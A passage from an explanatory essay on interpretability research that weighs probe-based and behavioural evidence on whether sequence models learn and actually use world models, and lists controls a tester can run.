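Beckmann and colleagues re-examined the behavioural tests from 2024. They did not run the inductive bias probe, which would have meant fine-tuning the taxi network on new labels, so their results don't show whether it would pass. They also used far more labelled data. When they compared networks, they averaged up to 100 states for each intersection, or about 450,000 in all, while each fine-tuned copy in the probe learns from 100 examples. A map that is easy to find with 450,000 labelled states may be very hard to connect to a new output with 100 examples.

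A tester could run the probe on this network twice, once on 20 intersections with the same legal moves and once on 20 with different legal moves. With 100 examples per set, each intersection would have about five labels. If the network did well on the intersections with different moves and badly on those with the same moves, affordance packing would be a likely cause, since the evidence already shows that the network has the map.

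Some of the other taxi networks do seem to lack a usable map. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections could be read reliably from the averaged features, and the street probes were right 23.5% of the time. Even for this network, the result depends on the decoder. In a separate experiment, a trained linear probe read the position correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged features. Yet edits based on the linear probe changed the next move as intended only 21% of the time, compared with 36% for edits based on the averages.

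### Readable is not the same as used

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria that help describe such cases. They count a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function can read the state from the raw input. It is *emergent* if no simple function can read the state from the output, and *causal* if it affects some aspect of the output.

The first criterion rules out some probe results as evidence. On the line of positions, the state is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which is a linear function of the list of moves. Recovering this position from a network with a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything. The same problem applies to a planet's velocity, which is roughly the difference between its last two positions divided by the time between them. The colours of the discs on an Othello board are a much better test, because captures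 make them a complicated function of the moves.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain the causal criterion by imagining a network whose activity has two parts. One contains a perfect world model, but later layers use only the other. A decoder would find the world model, even though removing it would not change the network's output. Fine-tuning changes those later layers, so an edit that works on the original task doesn't show whether the model uses the same structure on a new one.

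Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give a real example. They trained small transformers on nested brackets, such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Linear probes could read the depth of nesting from the network's activity, but removing that information had almost no effect on its predictions. Blocking one attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link.

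The paper's appendix reports that depth and distance did matter when the edits targeted the signals that determine where attention goes. So an edit that has no effect in one place doesn't prove that the network never uses the information.

#### Structure learned from a prompt

Something similar happens when language models learn from a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned an unrelated word to each square of a hidden grid, then gave models a long list of the words visited on a random walk through it. As the list grew, the models' internal representations of the words came to mirror the grid. The researchers call such a representation *deployable* if it plays a causal role in the response, and *inert* if it is present but unused.

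They then added examples of a rule, such as matching each word to the word two squares below it, and asked for a new match. Four openly available models did poorly, scoring at best about 40% on a 4×4 grid. For a one-square rule, randomly choosing a neighbour that had appeared in the walk would have scored 33%. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%. These models could therefore learn the rule from the examples, but had difficulty using a grid that they had to infer.

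The researchers ran the same test on Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which can reason at length before they answer. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly once the prompt described the layout. Newer models may do better, but testers can still supply the structure explicitly to find out whether the task is too hard or the model is failing to use what it has inferred.

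Learning from a prompt doesn't change any weights, so fine-tuning could not have damaged the grid. But the words' representations matched the grid less clearly in the examples of the rule than in the original walk. "Present but unused" can therefore mean that a representation exists at one point in the input but has weakened by the point where the model would have to use it.

### What fine-tuning changes

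A fine-tuned copy differs from the network the tester wants to learn about. In the replication by Internò and colleagues, fine-tuning an orbit network on forces made speed and radius harder to read from its activity.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a more general side effect in language models. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and computed the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. The average difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent that had these differences and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. The best agent without the differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

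The suspected cause of the traces is overfitting. If every fine-tuning example shares a theme, a model can reduce its error by shifting its activity towards that theme for all inputs. When the shifted part of the activity was replaced with its original value in three models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly reduced the traces, although one model then learned the false facts less well. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

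Nobody has looked for this effect in the probe's small networks, but the probe's datasets could produce it. On the five-position line, each dataset depends on five coin flips, which cannot split evenly, so one label is usually more common. A constant shift towards that label would reduce the training error, but it would also push all predictions in the same direction, raising R-IB and lowering D-IB regardless of what the network represents.

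The choice of fine-tuning task matters too. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer to answer seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. The transformer developed an internal map of the world. Park then fine-tuned it on one kind of question, with 100 invented cities added. After fine-tuning on angles, it could also use the new cities in the other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances.

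Both versions started from the same network with the same map, so the difference came from the fine-tuning task. Park tested whether a network adds new places to a map, which differs from learning new labels for known places. Still, his result is a good reason to use more than one family of synthetic tasks, since random labels may be one of the families that make poor use of the structure a model already has.

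### The case for judging by behaviour

A reasonable reply to these objections is that Vafa and colleagues designed the probe for models that people use "as tools for new tasks". Someone who fine-tunes a network on 100 examples needs good predictions, and a perfect map is of little use to them if it has no effect on those predictions. It also makes sense for the probe to include the side effects of fine-tuning, because the user will face them too.

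Their second point is that many groupings of the inputs may be readable from the same network, including the full board, the legal moves and the number of discs. A decoder can confirm that each is present but cannot show which one guides new learning. For example, with the shortest-route taxi network, the decoder that read position best was the worse guide to the network's behaviour.

This reply works for a user who has already chosen a network, a fine-tuning method and a kind of task, but it doesn't justify the broader conclusion that the network failed to learn the structure. A developer who accepted that conclusion might pay for new pretraining when more examples or a different fine-tuning method would have been enough. The Othello networks give reason for caution, because pretraining helped all of them on all three board tasks despite their weak probe scores.

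The accuracy with which structure can be decoded from a model can also help predict how much the model gains from later training. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes. They varied how much each network first practised predicting the cube's colours after a series of moves. They then trained all the networks in the same way to solve cubes, with a final stage that rewarded successful solutions. Across 41 networks for the 2×2×2 cube, the accuracy of linear probes for the colours correlated at 0.80 with the improvement from the final stage. For the 3×3×3 cube the correlation was 0.35, rising to 0.84 after they excluded the networks with the least accurate probes.

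Those correlations are much stronger evidence than anything published for the inductive bias probe. However, the last stage trained the networks on the same task as the stage before it, so it did not test adaptation to something new. More practice at predicting colours could also have improved both the probe results and the later learning without one causing the other.

### Controls for a tester

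No single measurement separates the three explanations, but a few controls narrow them down considerably. The original study included some of these:

| Control | What it checks | In the original study |
|---|---|---|
| A network known to use the state | Whether the procedure can produce a high score | No. The oracle is given the state directly |
| An untrained network | What the copies learn from fine-tuning alone | Yes for the five-position line and Othello, no for the orbit curves |
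| Other fine-tuning methods | Whether the failure depends on the method | No, though it varied the number of steps on Othello |
| Other dataset sizes | Whether more examples bring the state into use | Yes, from 10 to 500 examples, on Othello only |
| Rival state spaces | Which other grouping fits the predictions | In part, by splitting D-IB according to legal moves |
| A causal edit | Whether the new output depends on the represented state | No |

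The oracle shows that the synthetic tasks can be solved given the state, but not that fine-tuning a sequence model on 100 examples can ever yield a good score. To check that, a tester could use a positive control, which is a second network of the same design trained on the same sequences and also trained to predict the state, as Gupta and colleagues did. In their experiments, this extra training made the state easier to read, and edits to the state changed the next move more reliably.

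The tester should confirm with an edit that the second network uses the state. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes a simulation in which a network learned to report hidden quantities accurately without organising its activity around them, but only when training also penalised its readout. If the second network passes the edit check and still gets a low score, the probe's datasets or fine-tuning are probably at fault.

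Decoders need an untrained baseline as much as the probe does. A linear function of the taxi network's features predicted the latitude of unseen intersections with an R² of 0.99, but the same method reached 0.53 on a network with random weights. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) also reports that some quantities could be decoded well from a transformer before any training.

**Fine-tuning methods and data sizes.** The most useful alternative is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a new linear output on the 100 labels, once for each layer, which leaves the representation unchanged. If a middle layer gives a much better net score than full fine-tuning does, the network holds the state in a usable form and full fine-tuning fails to exploit it. A second variant is to mix the original next-token task into the fine-tuning, as Minder and colleagues' results suggest. The tester should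 run each method with several dataset sizes and include the untrained network every time, since it also learns more from larger datasets.

Besides legal moves, the tester should try rival state spaces that group inputs by something an untrained network could pick up easily, such as input length or the last move. Each state space should have its own synthetic datasets.

To run a causal edit, the tester first finds a direction for each state, for instance by averaging activity as Beckmann and colleagues did, and checks that swapping one state for another changes the next move appropriately. The tester then makes the same swap in each fine-tuned copy. Suppose a copy predicts 0 for position 2 on the line and 1 for position 4. If its new output depends on the represented position, replacing 2 with 4 inside the network should change the prediction from 0 to 1. Only copies that give the two positions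 different predictions are informative, and random edits of the same size serve as a baseline.

If the swap changes the next move in the original network but not the new output in the copies, the tester should find the directions again in each copy, because fine-tuning may have moved them. If the position can also be decoded accurately from the new directions, and swapping them at any layer still doesn't change the new output, the copies most likely contain the structure but don't use it.
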